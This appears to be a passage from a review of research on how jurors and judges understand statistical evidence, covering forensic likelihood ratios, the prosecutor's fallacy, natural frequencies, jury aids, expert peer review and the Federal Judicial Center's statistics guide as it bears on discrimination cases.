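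Thompson concluded from these experiments that there was no simple answer to whether juries can competently evaluate statistics. He thought the research should ease the fear behind the Minnesota rulings, because only a small minority of mock jurors committed the prosecutor's fallacy and most gave the evidence too little weight. He was more worried that jurors would overvalue a match from an unreliable test, or a match that partly repeated the reason the police had suspected the defendant. He called the research preliminary, and the claim about a "small minority" has only partly held up.

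### DNA, shoeprints and verbal scales

For *Lay Understanding of Forensic Statistics* (2015), Thompson and Newman recruited 541 American adults online to judge a sexual assault case. A witness had seen the defendant near the scene, but the defendant did not fit the victim's first description and had a credible alibi. Participants first gave a verdict assuming that a forensic test had been inconclusive, and only 3.6% voted guilty. They then assumed that the test had linked the defendant to DNA on a bathroom faucet or to a shoeprint on the floor. An expert described the strength of this evidence in one of three formats.

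| Format | Moderate evidence | Very strong evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random match probability | 1 in 100 people (or pairs of shoes) would match | 1 in 1 million would match |
| Likelihood ratio | The results are 100 times more likely if the trace came from the defendant (or his shoe) than from a random person (or shoe) | The results are 1 million times more likely |
| Verbal equivalent | "Moderate support" for the defendant (or his shoe) as the source | "Very strong support" |

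The conviction rate rose to 24% with DNA evidence but only 10% with a shoeprint, although the statistics were identical. Stronger evidence led to more convictions when the expert gave a random match probability, but made no significant difference to the conviction rate when the expert used likelihood ratios or words. The participants' estimates of the odds of guilt suggest that this was mainly a problem with shoeprints. People who heard about DNA took account of its strength whichever format the expert used, while those who heard about a shoeprint did so only with a random match probability. Thompson and Newman suspect that people already trust DNA, but that a claim about a shoe being "a million times more likely" sounds like a conclusion without evidence behind it. They did not test this explanation.

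The results also depended on how participants had to answer. Some wrote a number to say how many times more likely guilt was than innocence, or the reverse. Their median effective likelihood ratio was 1.5, so the evidence hardly changed their estimates. Others ticked a box on a 17-step scale from "impossible" to "certain", on which most steps changed the odds by a factor of about ten. They moved about two steps for DNA, an effective ratio of around 100, and one step for shoeprints, a ratio of around 10. At least some of the apparent tendency to underuse statistics may therefore be due to the answer format. The scale could also have exaggerated people's responses, if they chose a position without paying much attention to the numbers.

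Thompson and Newman also used a fairer version of the Bayesian comparison. They asked each participant how likely it was that an innocent man would be incriminated by coincidence (C), by a laboratory error (L) or because someone had framed him (F). The likelihood ratio should then be:

likelihood ratio = 1 / [F + C(1 − F) + L(1 − C)(1 − F)]

When all three probabilities are small, the ratio is roughly 1 divided by their sum. Suppose a juror accepts that the chance of a coincidence is one in a million, but thinks laboratory error and framing each have a chance of 1 in 1,000. The ratio is then about 500, not a million. A juror who gives "one in a million" far less weight than a ratio of a million would justify may simply be allowing for laboratory error or framing.

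By this standard, participants who used the 17-step scale gave DNA evidence about the right weight, but gave shoeprints less weight than their own estimates of error justified. Participants who wrote in their own odds still gave the evidence far too little weight. Their median effective ratio was 1.5, while their estimates of error implied about 98.

Participants were much worse at recognising mistaken statements. Asked whether various statements correctly interpreted the expert's testimony, 64% accepted at least one of two versions of the prosecutor's fallacy, and 49% accepted the defence attorney's fallacy. More than a quarter accepted both fallacies. Yet on average they rated their own understanding at 6 out of 7. As with the Dutch judges and lawyers, their ratings did not match their actual understanding.

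The 64% is far higher than the 13% in the robbery experiment, largely because the students in that experiment had to make the mistake themselves, while here participants only had to agree with it. Many may have agreed because the statement sounded like the testimony. For example, 91% of those who had heard a likelihood ratio accepted the version of the fallacy worded as "times more likely", compared with 57% of those who had heard a random match probability. Asking people whether they agree with a statement is less suited to measuring how they reason on their own, but it is a more realistic test of what happens when a lawyer slightly misstates the expert's evidence.

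Mock jurors who accepted only the prosecutor's fallacy convicted 32% of the time, compared with 3% for those who accepted only its opposite. The fallacies may have caused the verdicts, but jurors could also have accepted whichever statement suited a verdict they had already reached.

Only 26% of the participants who heard the verbal version accepted either statement of the prosecutor's fallacy, but using words instead of numbers causes another problem. In *The expression and interpretation of uncertain forensic science evidence*, Martire, Kemp and colleagues (2013) compared likelihood ratios of 4.5, 450 and 495,000 with the phrases that British forensic standards assign to them. A ratio of 4.5 made mock jurors think the defendant slightly more likely to be guilty, as it should. The corresponding phrase, "weak or limited" support for the prosecution's hypothesis, made them think he was less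 likely to be guilty, which Martire and colleagues call the weak evidence effect.

In a follow-up experiment, 64% of mock jurors who heard only the verbal phrase showed this effect, compared with 13% of those who heard the number. The figure fell to 32% when people were shown the whole verbal scale and could see that "weak" evidence still supported the prosecution. Some of the effect may be reasonable, because a juror might infer from a weak expert report that the prosecution had looked for something better and failed to find it. But the expert meant that the evidence pointed towards guilt, and most people who heard only the phrase took it as pointing away from guilt.

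### Whether any format is best

In *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?*, Morrison, Bali and colleagues (2025) reviewed 17 papers that presented numerical likelihood ratios to participants, often alongside other formats. Their team included Martire and Thompson, so they were partly criticising their own earlier work. They distinguished five ways a person can show comprehension.

| Criterion | What it requires |
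|---|---|
| Consistency | Giving equal weight to equally strong evidence |
| Sensitivity | Giving more weight to stronger evidence |
| Coherence | Avoiding logical errors such as the prosecutor's fallacy |
| Ability | Applying what the expert explained to a new problem |
| Orthodoxy | Changing one's estimate as Bayes' rule requires |

A person can meet some of these criteria and fail others. The students in the robbery experiment changed their estimates in the right direction, but by too little to be orthodox.

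With a few exceptions, participants were sensitive to differences in the strength of evidence in every format, but most of the studies compared only two values, one fairly low and one very high. In one study that used five, people gave about the same answers for likelihood ratios of 5 and 55, and higher but roughly equal answers for 550, 5,500 and 550,000. Morrison and colleagues suggest that people may divide likelihood ratios into "small" and "large", with the boundary somewhere between 100 and 450. If so, a juror would treat evidence that should raise the odds 500-fold the same as evidence that should raise them 500,000-fold.

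Hardly any participants changed their odds by the likelihood ratio the expert gave. When that ratio was 1 million, the median effective ratio (the one implied by the change in participants' odds) was often below 10. No format for presenting the statistic was consistently better than the others. In several of the studies, however, the expert's statistic concerned who had left a trace, while participants had to estimate guilt, and an innocent person can leave a fingerprint. Many participants may also have doubted the expert or the method. Either would make participants who understood the statistic appear to have misunderstood it.

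The results on coherence are mixed. Numbers are better than words for avoiding the weak evidence effect. Words seemed better for avoiding the prosecutor's fallacy in Thompson and Newman's experiment, but in a later study 84% of people who had heard the verbal version failed to reject a statement of the fallacy, compared with 74% for random match probabilities and 93% for likelihood ratios. When participants only gave estimates before and after the evidence, the fallacy was much rarer, at 2% to 17% in the two papers for which Morrison and colleagues give rates. Even those rates are hard to measure, because correct reasoning can lead to the same answer as the fallacy. For example, someone who starts at even odds and correctly multiplies them by a likelihood ratio of 50 gets 50 to 1, and so does someone who commits the fallacy.

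Morrison and colleagues conclude that existing research does not show which format is best. They still recommend that future studies concentrate on numerical likelihood ratios. Verbal phrases have no fixed meaning, and a random match probability can replace the likelihood ratio only when a true source would be certain to match, which is not true of most kinds of forensic evidence. They also want researchers to use video testimony, test groups as well as individuals, and explain likelihood ratios to participants. Almost none of the existing studies gave an explanation, and the one experiment that tested one had disappointing results.

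### Real juries and deliberation

Hans takes a more favourable view of juries, based mostly on real trials. In the classic study, *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked judges who had presided over jury trials what verdict they would have reached. The judge agreed with the jury in 78% of criminal trials and 78% of civil ones. Most disagreements arose where the evidence could support either verdict. Later studies also found high agreement. They found that the strength of the evidence, whether assessed by judges or jurors, predicts verdicts better than any other factor.

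Agreement with a judge does not prove that jurors understood the evidence. Some agreement would happen by chance. If juries convicted in 65% of trials and judges in 80%, and neither paid any attention to the evidence, they would still agree 59% of the time. Judges and jurors also make some of the same mistakes, and if both commit the prosecutor's fallacy, they may well reach the same wrong verdict. In addition, few trials depend on a statistic. If a confession and three witnesses point to the defendant, jurors can reach the right verdict without understanding the DNA evidence.

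Hans has a better argument, which is that judges and juries disagree no more often in complex trials than in simple ones. If confusion were leading juries to wrong verdicts, they should disagree with judges more often when the evidence is harder. But this argument assumes that difficult evidence confuses judges less than jurors, and Steiner-Dillon found that judges have little advantage on questions outside the law.

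Shari Diamond and colleagues gathered more direct evidence by studying 50 real civil juries in Arizona, where jurors may put questions to witnesses. The jurors asked experts 257 questions, of which only about 6% concerned the expert's credentials or experience, while a third concerned causation. In the videotaped deliberations, jurors who understood the evidence better tended to help the others and to have the most influence. So these jurors did more than trust whichever expert seemed more impressive, though a juror can ask a good question and still not understand the answer.

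Richard Lempert examined 13 complex trials that scholars or journalists had studied closely, and judged 11 of the verdicts to be at least moderately defensible. He blamed the lawyers or the court for much of what went wrong in the others. In an asbestos case, for example, jurors assumed that every plaintiff would become as ill as the worst affected, because the defence called nobody to explain that the disease varies in severity. A defensible verdict is a fairly low standard, but it is the one that matters to the parties, and to reach one jurors need to understand only enough to decide the case, not everything an expert does.

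The evidence on deliberation is mixed. In a mock-jury study of mitochondrial DNA, deliberation improved understanding most among jurors with less formal education. Hans also cites research in which members of diverse juries made better contributions to the discussion. For a jury to benefit, at least one member has to see the right answer and be able to persuade the others. Many people can recognise a mistake about causation once somebody points it out. On the statistical tasks Thompson describes, however, discussion sometimes helped a little and sometimes not at all, perhaps because nobody in the group could explain the answer. Studies of individual mock jurors may therefore underestimate how well juries reason in general, but less so for the particular errors they measured.

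### From forensic matches to statistics about groups

The 17 papers in the review all concerned DNA, fingerprints, footwear or voice recordings. A claim that an employer's software discriminates involves a different kind of number, and only some of these findings are likely to apply.

Confusion between two conditional probabilities probably carries over to algorithmic fairness, because it comes from the form of the statement. If people accept a reversed statement about DNA because it sounds like what the expert said, they could easily make the same mistake when a lawyer presents the share of qualified people who are selected as the share of selected people who are qualified. They may also be just as confident that they have understood.

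Discrimination statistics have one advantage, which is that a fairness measure always compares at least two groups. Mock jurors were good at ranking pieces of evidence they saw together and poor at judging one on its own. Most people will see that 56% is more than 44%, but an impact ratio of 79% is harder to judge because it is a single number with nothing to compare it with. Jurors may double-count this evidence too. If a plaintiff shows that a firm promotes women at a lower rate than men and that few of its managers are women, the second fact may largely follow from the first.

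The finding that people give statistics too little weight is much less certain to apply to disparate-impact cases. In a criminal case, the match is evidence for a conclusion about a particular person, and Bayes' rule gives how much it should change the probability of that conclusion. In a disparate-impact case, the gap between the groups is part of what the plaintiff must prove. Experts may agree on the size of the gap and still dispute which covariates to include, and Bayes' rule doesn't settle that dispute. Without an agreed right answer, researchers can't say that a mock juror has given the gap too little weight.

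The comparison is closer when one employee claims intentional discrimination and supports the claim with statistics about the whole firm. Thompson distinguishes a statistic about how common a trait is, like the 2% for matching hair, from one that directly gives the frequency of the thing in dispute. The usual example of the second kind is a hit-and-run accident in a city where 85% of the cabs are green and 15% are blue. A witness who identifies colours correctly 80% of the time says the cab was blue. Of every 100 cabs, the witness would correctly call 12 of the 15 blue ones blue and wrongly call 17 of the 85 green ones blue, so the probability that the cab was blue is 12 in 29, or 41%. People typically answer 80%, neglecting the base rate as many judges did in the barrel problem.

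Evidence that a firm often passes over qualified women is like the share of green cabs, because it bears directly on how likely it is that this woman was one of them. If jurors treat it as most people treat the share of cabs, they will focus on the testimony about her own case and neglect the firm's record. But Thompson warns that people may use this kind of statistic differently from statistics about matching hair and blood, so experiments on those matches cannot show whether jurors would neglect the firm's record.

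## Trials of formats, tutorials and other aids

Most of the magistrate judges got the barrel problem wrong, but they saw only the separate rates and had to work out how to combine them. The problem is much easier with a table of counts for a million barrels.

Psychologists call counts like these natural frequencies. They all come from one population and keep its original totals, so something rare still looks rare. A bare "1 in 1,000" is not a natural frequency, because it doesn't show how many people of each kind the population contains.

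### Counting people

*Communicating Statistical DNA Evidence* (Lindsey, Hertwig and Gigerenzer, 2003) tested natural frequencies with 127 advanced law students and 27 legal professionals in Germany. An expert's written testimony gave the same facts in one of two formats.

| | Percentages | Counts |
|---|---|---|
| Men who fit the description of the attacker | 10 million | 10 million |
| Those who have the DNA profile from the crime scene | 0.0001% | About 10 |
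| Men with the profile whom the test would match | Practically all | Practically all |
| Men without the profile whom the test would match by mistake | 0.001% | About 100 of 9,999,990 |

With the counts, the arithmetic is short. About 110 men would match and 10 of them have the profile, so a man who matches has a 9% chance of having it. Only one man left the trace, so the chance that a man who matches is the source is 1 in 110, or 0.9%. Getting the 9% from the percentages requires Bayes' rule:

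(0.0001% × 100%) / (0.0001% × 100% + 99.9999% × 0.001%) ≈ 9%

Each participant read two realistic rape case files, one in each format. For each file, they estimated both probabilities and gave a verdict. In one case, the victim had identified the defendant before the DNA test. In the other, the police had found him by searching a DNA databank, and there was little other evidence against him.

When the expert used percentages, only one student and a few of the professionals worked out the correct probabilities. When the expert used counts, 40% to 50% of the students and 70% to 75% of the professionals did. The share of guilty verdicts was also 50% to 100% higher with percentages than with counts.

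Most of the wrong answers to the percentage version were of two kinds. Between 50% and 60% of all answers came from subtracting the frequency of the profile from 100%, which makes the defendant look almost certain to be the source. Another 35% to 40% repeated a number from the testimony. Lack of effort doesn't explain the errors, since a cash bonus for correct answers made no difference and most people spent about two hours on the task. Half of them had just seen the evidence as counts, which had helped them reach the answer but hadn't taught them a method they could use again on the percentages.

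David Kaye, who edited the journal and later co-wrote the statistics guide for federal judges, pointed out in the same issue that the two formats differed in more than their units. People who saw counts learned how many men would match correctly and how many by mistake, so they only had to divide one number by a total, while people who saw percentages had to reverse a conditional probability. Lindsey and colleagues largely agree, writing that natural frequencies help because part of the calculation is already done. An expert therefore can't expect the same benefit from merely replacing "0.0001%" with "1 in a million".

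A more serious problem for courts is that someone has to choose the population of possible sources. The answer of 0.9% assumes that all 10 million men are equally likely to have left the trace. Suppose other evidence narrows them to 100 men, including the defendant. The expected number of mistaken or coincidental matches among the other 99 is about 0.001, so the probability that the defendant is the source is 99.9%. To express this in whole numbers, the expert would have to describe 10,000 such cases, in which 10,000 true sources and about 11 other men match. The prosecution and defence would certainly disagree about which count the jury should see.

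The participants may not have noticed this problem. They convicted about as often when the only real evidence was a databank match as when the victim had also identified the defendant. The counts improved the participants' arithmetic, but there is no sign that they helped anyone combine the DNA evidence with the rest of the case. *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, by Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese, raises the related concern that natural frequencies may be less suitable when a doctor has to interpret several tests in a row.

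Lawyers can also use counts to make evidence look weak. In experiments by Jonathan Koehler that Lindsey and colleagues describe, some mock jurors read that the suspect would have a 0.1% probability of matching if he were not the source, and most of them were 99% certain that he was the source. Others read that one in 1,000 people in Houston who were not the source would also match, and more than a third of that group were 99% certain that he was not the source. To avoid this, a judge could require the expert to give both versions.

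Hiring cases are better suited to counts because the employer's records contain real ones. An expert doesn't have to invent a population to say that 48 of the 56 people selected from group A were qualified. The parties may still disagree about who was qualified, but this disagreement is visible in the table, whereas a percentage can hide it.

### Explaining the statistic

Natural frequencies spare people a calculation. An expert could instead explain what the statistic means and let them do the calculation, as most courts would probably expect of a good witness.

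*Does explaining the meaning of likelihood ratios improve lay understanding?* (Thompson, Grady and Morrison, 2025) used videos of an expert presenting a likelihood ratio. Some participants also heard the expert explain what a likelihood ratio means. All participants gave odds before and after the testimony, so the researchers could compare each person's effective likelihood ratio with the one the expert had presented.

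The two ratios were equal for a slightly higher percentage of the people who heard the explanation. The explanation did not reduce the percentage whose final odds were consistent with the prosecutor's fallacy. Thompson and colleagues concluded that the results did not convincingly show that the explanation improved understanding.

As in the earlier experiments, some people in both groups could have reasoned correctly and still looked mistaken on these measures. Even so, an explanation that worked well should have produced more than a small difference between the groups.

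The result makes sense if jurors mainly struggle to use the likelihood ratio, since they can understand a definition and still not know how to apply it. Applying the ratio means expressing the rest of the evidence as odds and then multiplying, which few people have ever done. A worked example might help more than a definition, but it would still raise the question of what starting odds to use.

The choice of format may also matter less in a real case than in a short experiment. According to *Current state*, a review of research on how DNA passes between people and objects, Bali and Martire gave people an entire expert report instead of an extract. People's assessments did not differ significantly whether the report expressed its conclusion as a random match probability, a likelihood ratio, a verbal phrase or a categorical statement. This result conflicts with some earlier experiments, perhaps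 because a full report contains many other things that affect how convincing it is.

### Comics and videos

Baxter, Ridgway and colleagues (2025), in *Can science comics aid lay audiences' comprehension of forensic science?*, studied The Evidence Chamber, an online mock murder trial that forensic scientists at the University of Dundee created with a group of digital artists. They analysed the discussions of 106 people in 21 performances of about 90 minutes each. The participants watched actors give expert evidence on DNA and on how a person walks, discussed it as a jury, and later read a short comic about each method.

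Investigators in the story had found the defendant's DNA on a light switch in the victim's house. After the testimony, many participants wondered whether someone else could have carried it there. After reading the comic, they understood that DNA can pass from one person to another through a handshake and then onto an object. They began to suggest how an acquaintance who worked at the house could have carried the defendant's DNA there from the pub. One participant said, "I would have been lost without the comic books".

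The comic gave people useful information, but the study doesn't show that drawings work better than words. The designers had deliberately made the expert's DNA testimony technical and fast, and the expert had not explained DNA transfer clearly. A plain written paragraph about transfer might have had the same effect. The researchers also looked for themes in what participants said and did not test their comprehension. The participants had chosen to spend an evening at a mock trial, some of them as part of a science festival.

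Every jury in the study heard the same testimony and then received the same comics, so there was no control group, but some of the publicity suggested there was one. UWE Bristol's *Comics could help explain science in court, study finds* describes two groups of jurors, and Forensic Magazine's *Study* mentions control groups that heard only the expert and were more confused about probability.

The gains that Baxter and colleagues describe are in understanding how DNA travels, and there is little sign that the comics helped with the numbers. After the testimony, one participant asked whether something "a billion times more likely" than something else might still have only a 2% chance. This was an excellent question, because a likelihood ratio does not by itself give a probability. A juror in a British court could not put it directly to the expert.

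A few participants found the comics patronising or out of place in a murder trial, and one couldn't read the text because it was all in capitals. Others wanted a transcript of the testimony, which would be much easier for a court to supply. Baxter and colleagues also cite a British mock-jury study of DNA evidence in which illustrations did not improve comprehension, and an American one in which PowerPoint slides improved recall but also made the evidence more persuasive. A court should worry about such an aid, because the side with the better slides might win because of them.

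Videos can prepare jurors for expert testimony. In *A Forensic Science Informational Video Can Help Mock Jurors Evaluate Forensic Expert Testimony*, LaBat, Goldfarb and colleagues (2023) had participants read a case summary and then rate five pieces of forensic testimony, each of which broke the guidelines for what experts may say in court. Participants who were randomly assigned to watch an informational video beforehand gave lower ratings to both the testimony and the expert.

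LaBat and colleagues take this as a sign that viewers recognised the violations. The experiment had a randomly assigned comparison group, so it is better evidence than the comic study that its aid changed people's judgments. However, a video that made people distrust all forensic experts would also have lowered their ratings of five bad ones. A useful video has to lower ratings of improper testimony without lowering ratings of sound testimony.

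### Opposing experts

Courts traditionally rely on the other side's expert to expose weak evidence, but this can also make jurors distrust expert evidence in general. Hans describes an experiment by Lora Levett and Margaret Bull Kovera in which mock jurors received expert testimony based on either good or poor research. Some also received testimony from an opposing expert. This made them more sceptical of the first expert even when the research was good, and did not make them better at noticing flaws in the poor research. In another of Kovera's experiments, about a hostile work environment, cross-examination didn't make students more sensitive to the quality of an expert's research either.

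A rebuttal may work better when it is about the evidence in the case. Gregory Mitchell and Brandon Garrett found that a defence expert could neutralise fingerprint evidence by saying the print was too poor to judge, or that it excluded the defendant. Testimony about the error rates of fingerprint examiners in general was less effective. But in a later study of firearms evidence, a defence expert reduced the effect of the prosecution's testimony by describing research on the method's limitations.

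None of these results shows that jurors reached a more accurate view. If one expert cancels out another, jurors may ignore good statistics as readily as bad ones. In a discrimination case this would favour the employer, since the plaintiff usually has to prove the disparity.

### Notebooks, checklists and tutorials

In 1993 the Arizona trial judge B. Michael Dann argued that courts should treat jurors more like students, letting them take notes and question witnesses, and teaching them the relevant law at the start of the trial instead of the end. Dann, Hans, David Kaye, Erin Farley and Stephanie Albertson later tested some of these ideas.

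In one study, community residents acting as mock jurors watched a one-hour video of a trial in which two experts disagreed about mitochondrial DNA from hairs in a suspect's sweatshirt. People inherit this kind of DNA from their mothers, so it can't distinguish between relatives on the mother's side, and unrelated people may share it too. The researchers varied whether jurors could take notes, ask the experts questions, use a notebook containing the experts' slides and a glossary, or follow a checklist that guided them through the decision. They tested the jurors' understanding of the science before and after deliberation.

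Jurors with notebooks or checklists understood the evidence better. Note-taking and questions made no difference, although Hans says they often help in other studies. The trial lasted only an hour, so jurors had little to forget. Notes would probably be more useful in a trial lasting several weeks. Notebooks and checklists also give jurors correct information in writing, whereas a juror who misunderstands a number will copy the mistake into their notes.

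The researchers also asked the jurors about their attitudes to science. Those with more reservations about science understood the evidence less well, as did those who feared the DNA sample was contaminated. Enthusiasm about what science can achieve was unrelated to comprehension. Distrust may make people pay less attention, but people who find science difficult may also come to distrust it. If distrust is the cause, a clearer explanation will not be enough for these jurors.

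Lawyers could ask about such attitudes when they select a jury. In a federal trial over whether the weedkiller Roundup had caused Edwin Hardeman's cancer, the questionnaire for prospective jurors asked about training in statistics, toxicology and epidemiology but not about trust in science. Some people would choose special juries of educated people for complex cases, as England and the United States once did. Hans warns against special juries. Better-educated jurors understand scientific evidence better on average, but in one study of climate change the people with the most scientific knowledge were the most biased in how they interpreted the evidence.

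Courts can also teach jurors the background before the experts testify. Judges in patent cases often receive tutorials of this kind, usually arranged by the parties. The Federal Judicial Center, the research and education agency of the federal courts, made a video tutorial about patents that could do the same for jurors. In a small study it greatly increased their knowledge, but some patent lawyers objected that it favored the patent office. A tutorial on fairness measures could face a stronger version of this objection, because simply presenting equal selection rates first, or calling one measure "fairness" and another "accuracy", could suggest to jurors which side should win.

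### Independent advice for judges

Judges can learn statistics themselves or get help from someone who knows it. Federal judges have a reference manual and can attend courses, but Faigman thinks it "deeply unlikely" that judges will become well trained in science, since many went to law school partly to get away from it. Training also doesn't guarantee that judges will notice flaws in a study. In the experiment with flawed studies, judges with scientific training did better than other judges on only one of the three flaws.

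Judges may also appoint their own experts. A court-appointed expert can testify like any other witness, while a technical adviser teaches the judge about the subject without giving evidence. In *Association of Mexican-American Educators v. California* (2000), a discrimination suit over a skills test for teachers, a federal appeals court upheld a trial judge's use of such an adviser.

Judges rarely use either option. They consider outside experts expensive and worry about interfering with the adversarial system, in which each side presents its own case and the court decides between them. Faigman argues that this system is particularly bad at showing judges what most scientists think. If the opinions in a field form a bell curve, each lawyer has a reason to hire an expert from the tail that favours the client. Once hired, experts come under pressure to help their side, and may state their views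 more strongly or leave out their doubts. The judge then hears two extreme opinions and can't tell whether the field is divided.

Faigman proposes sending the parties' expert reports to independent scientists for peer review, as journals do with manuscripts. The core idea came from Judge Jack Weinstein, who suggested publishing expert testimony in professional journals so that other scientists could criticise it. Weinstein had once set aside a jury's verdict in a vaccine case, partly because the plaintiff's expert had published nothing on the subject.

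Under Faigman's proposal, a non-profit organisation, ideally linked to a body such as the National Academies, would run the reviews. The reviewers would know the broader field but need not specialise in the narrow question in dispute, because people who have devoted their careers to a method are unlikely to be neutral about it. They would not know who had written the report. The parties could object to a reviewer and respond to the reviews, and the reviewers would be paid through the court.

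The reviewers would assess only methods and findings that apply beyond the case. In a suit over a toxic chemical, for example, they could say whether smoking can also cause the illness and how an expert should allow for it, but they would accept the report's account of how much the plaintiff smoked. In a hiring case, they could presumably say whether a regression omitted a covariate that labour economists normally include. They could not decide whether the law requires the employer to equalise selection rates or error rates.

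One objection is that judges who won't appoint experts, out of loyalty to the adversarial system, won't want peer reviewers either. Faigman replies that reviewers would threaten that system much less than appointed experts would. They would not replace the parties' experts, would testify only if someone separately invited them to, and would cost less than an appointed expert.

This addresses the worry about who controls the trial better than the worry about influence. A judge who can't tell which expert is right may adopt the reviewer's opinion, even though the losing side had no chance to cross-examine the reviewer. The risk is greater when there is no jury to decide the facts. Peer review also tends to favour established views, as Faigman admits, though he thinks this suits courts, which are poorly placed to recognise a scientific breakthrough. In criminal cases, expert reports often contain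 little more than a conclusion, which leaves a reviewer almost nothing to assess.

Faigman and Amit Lakhani founded JuriLytics, a company that arranged peer reviews of expert reports for lawyers and judges. The trial judge appointed the company as a technical adviser in a Mississippi case that reached the state's supreme court in 2017. It supplied two reviews of each side's reports on auditing standards and two on causation and damages.

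JuriLytics went out of business in 2020, during the pandemic. Faigman describes two problems with demand, though he does not blame any one cause. Many lawyers wanted feedback that supported their case rather than a neutral account of the science. Judges were somewhat reluctant to hire a for-profit company, and several told Faigman that they would probably welcome the same service from a non-profit. A non-profit service would address the judges' concern but not the lawyers', so it would probably depend on judges to order the reviews.

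## The Federal Judicial Center's guide to statistics

Federal judges can use the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* to check an expert's statistics without appointing an adviser. The Federal Judicial Center, which Congress created in 1967 to do research and training for the federal courts, sends printed copies to federal judges. Lawyers and state judges can read the manual online.

### Four editions

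The Center produced the first edition of the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (Federal Judicial Center, 1994) with the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a charitable foundation. A year earlier, *Daubert* had made trial judges responsible for assessing scientific reliability, and most of them had never studied the fields that experts testified about. The manual gave them guides to subjects such as toxicology, DNA evidence and statistics. It also had chapters on court-appointed experts and special masters (outsiders who handle part of a case for the judge), for disputes that a judge could not manage alone.

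The National Academies later joined the Center as co-publisher. For the fourth edition, one of their committees chose the topics, commissioned the authors and sent the manual to outside reviewers. The National Academies describe the manual as a guide to managing expert testimony and understanding scientific methods, and stress that it does not tell judges which kinds of evidence to admit.

David Kaye, a law professor, and David Freedman, a statistician at Berkeley, wrote the statistics guide for the first three editions of the Center's manual. Freedman died while the third version of the guide, *Reference Guide on Statistics* (Kaye and Freedman, 2011), was in production. Hal Stern, a statistician at the University of California, Irvine, replaced him for the fourth edition. The Center released that edition, *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence, Fourth Edition* (Kagan, Kaye and colleagues,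 2025), on 31 December 2025, with a foreword by Supreme Court Justice Elena Kagan. Schachtman Law's *A New Year, A New Reference Manual* reports that publication was originally planned for 2023, when Kaye and Stern finished their research.

The guide's title became *Reference Guide on Statistics and Research Methods* in the fourth edition, though the third already covered research methods. Both editions cover the same three questions: how the data were collected, how they are presented, and what can be inferred from them. The fourth adds sections on the limits of p-values and on machine learning. Its new appendix covers conditional probability and Bayes' rule, whereas the third edition's appendix included a worked example on sex discrimination in salaries. The guide has grown from 84 pages in 1994 to 92 in 2011 and 114 now.

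### How the data were collected

The guide begins with data collection because no calculation can repair badly gathered data. Its best-known example is the *Literary Digest* magazine's poll before the 1936 presidential election. From 2.4 million replies, the magazine predicted that Alf Landon would beat Franklin Roosevelt by 57% to 43%, but Roosevelt won by 62% to 38%. The magazine had taken names from telephone books, club rosters and similar lists when only one household in four had a telephone, so it reached too many wealthy people. Only 24% of the 10 million people who received a questionnaire returned it, and Roosevelt's opponents were probably more likely to reply.

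With 2.4 million replies, the standard error on Landon's share would have been about 0.03 percentage points, but the prediction was wrong by 19 points. A judge who looked only at the sample size or the standard error would have thought the poll extremely accurate.

The guide also distinguishes reliability from validity, which lawyers often confuse. A measurement is reliable, in the statistical sense, if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Employers defending a hiring test try to prove its validity by showing that people with higher scores do the job better. Plaintiffs may answer that the ratings used to measure job performance are biased. This is the same dispute as the one over who counts as "qualified" in the hiring example.

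Kaye and Stern describe a tutoring firm that hires only people who had near-perfect scores on college entrance exams. High scorers may well make better tutors, but the firm cannot tell from its own records, because it never hired anyone with a lower score. Similarly, an employer that uses software to choose staff knows how the people it hired performed, but not how the people it rejected would have performed, so it cannot calculate the software's false negative rate from those records alone.

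### How the data are presented

A lawyer can make the same gap between two groups look large or small by choosing how to express it. Suppose a university admits 5% of men and 1% of women. The difference is 4 percentage points, but a woman is only a fifth as likely as a man to be admitted. The university's lawyer could instead compare the rejection rates, which are 99% for women and 95% for men, and say that a woman is only 1.04 times as likely to be rejected.

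Kaye and Stern also describe the odds ratio. The odds of admission are 1 to 19 for a man and 1 to 99 for a woman, and dividing the woman's odds by the man's gives 19/99, or about 0.19. Comparing rejections instead of admissions inverts this fraction, so neither side gains by switching between the two. The table applies all four measures to the university and to the hiring software described earlier, which selected 56% of group A and 44% of group B.

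| | University (women compared with men) | Hiring software (group B compared with group A) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in selection rates | 4 points | 12 points |
| Ratio of selection rates | 20% | 79% |
| Ratio of rejection rates | 104% | 127% |
| Odds ratio | 0.19 | 0.62 |

The software looks worse than the university by the first measure and much better by the second. Kaye and Stern point out that the odds ratio has good mathematical properties but may be harder to understand than a simple difference or ratio. They also cite Joseph Kadane, who thinks odds ratios are natural and easy to interpret, but he is a statistician, and statisticians are probably not the best judges of what other people find easy.

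The guide advises asking for the counts behind any percentage. In one example, a manufacturer advertised a home pregnancy test as 99.5% accurate because it had made one mistake in 200 uses. But 198 of the 200 women were pregnant, so only two could have received a false positive. A company selling hiring software could similarly advertise high accuracy after testing the software on very few people from one group.

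### What may be inferred

The guide's section on inference is mainly about chance, and it warns mainly against reading a p-value as the probability that chance produced the result. Kaye and Stern call this reversal of a conditional probability the transposition fallacy, a term that also covers the prosecutor's fallacy. They illustrate it with the US Senate, where 75 of the 100 senators in 2024 were men, though hardly any men are senators.

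The footnotes list courts that made the mistake, including the Supreme Court. In *Vasquez v. Hillery* (1986), a case about excluding black people from a grand jury, the Court referred to a 2 in 1,000 probability that the pattern "was attributable to chance". In *McDaniel v. Brown* (2010), a DNA analyst had turned a random match probability of 1 in 3 million into the probability that the defendant was not the source. (The guide gives this probability as 0.000033, which is correct only as a percentage.)

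The fallacy can also make weak evidence seem to satisfy a legal standard. In a civil case, the plaintiff must show that a claim is more likely than not to be true. In *Giles v. Wyeth* (2007), a plaintiff whose study had a p-value of 15% argued that this meant "85% certainty", which would meet that standard. By the same reasoning, a p-value of 49% would also meet it, although chance alone would produce a result like that about half the time.

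Kaye and Stern also warn against treating statistical significance as a measure of how large a gap is. In their example, a company hires 52% of male applicants and 49% of female applicants. If 20,000 people of each sex had applied, the p-value would be about 2 in a billion, but the gap would still be 3 percentage points. Hiring software may screen so many applicants that even a small gap can be statistically significant. It is also a mistake to treat a result that is not significant as proof of no discrimination, because the sample may have been too small to reveal it.

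Making many comparisons also raises the chance of a false finding. If an expert checks 20 divisions of a company that treats everyone alike, and the results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one division will show a gap significant at the 5% level. An expert who compares several groups on several fairness measures can get a "significant" result by chance in the same way. Kaye and Stern want experts to disclose every comparison they made. They also suggest that courts could sometimes require the parties to specify their analysis before collecting the data.

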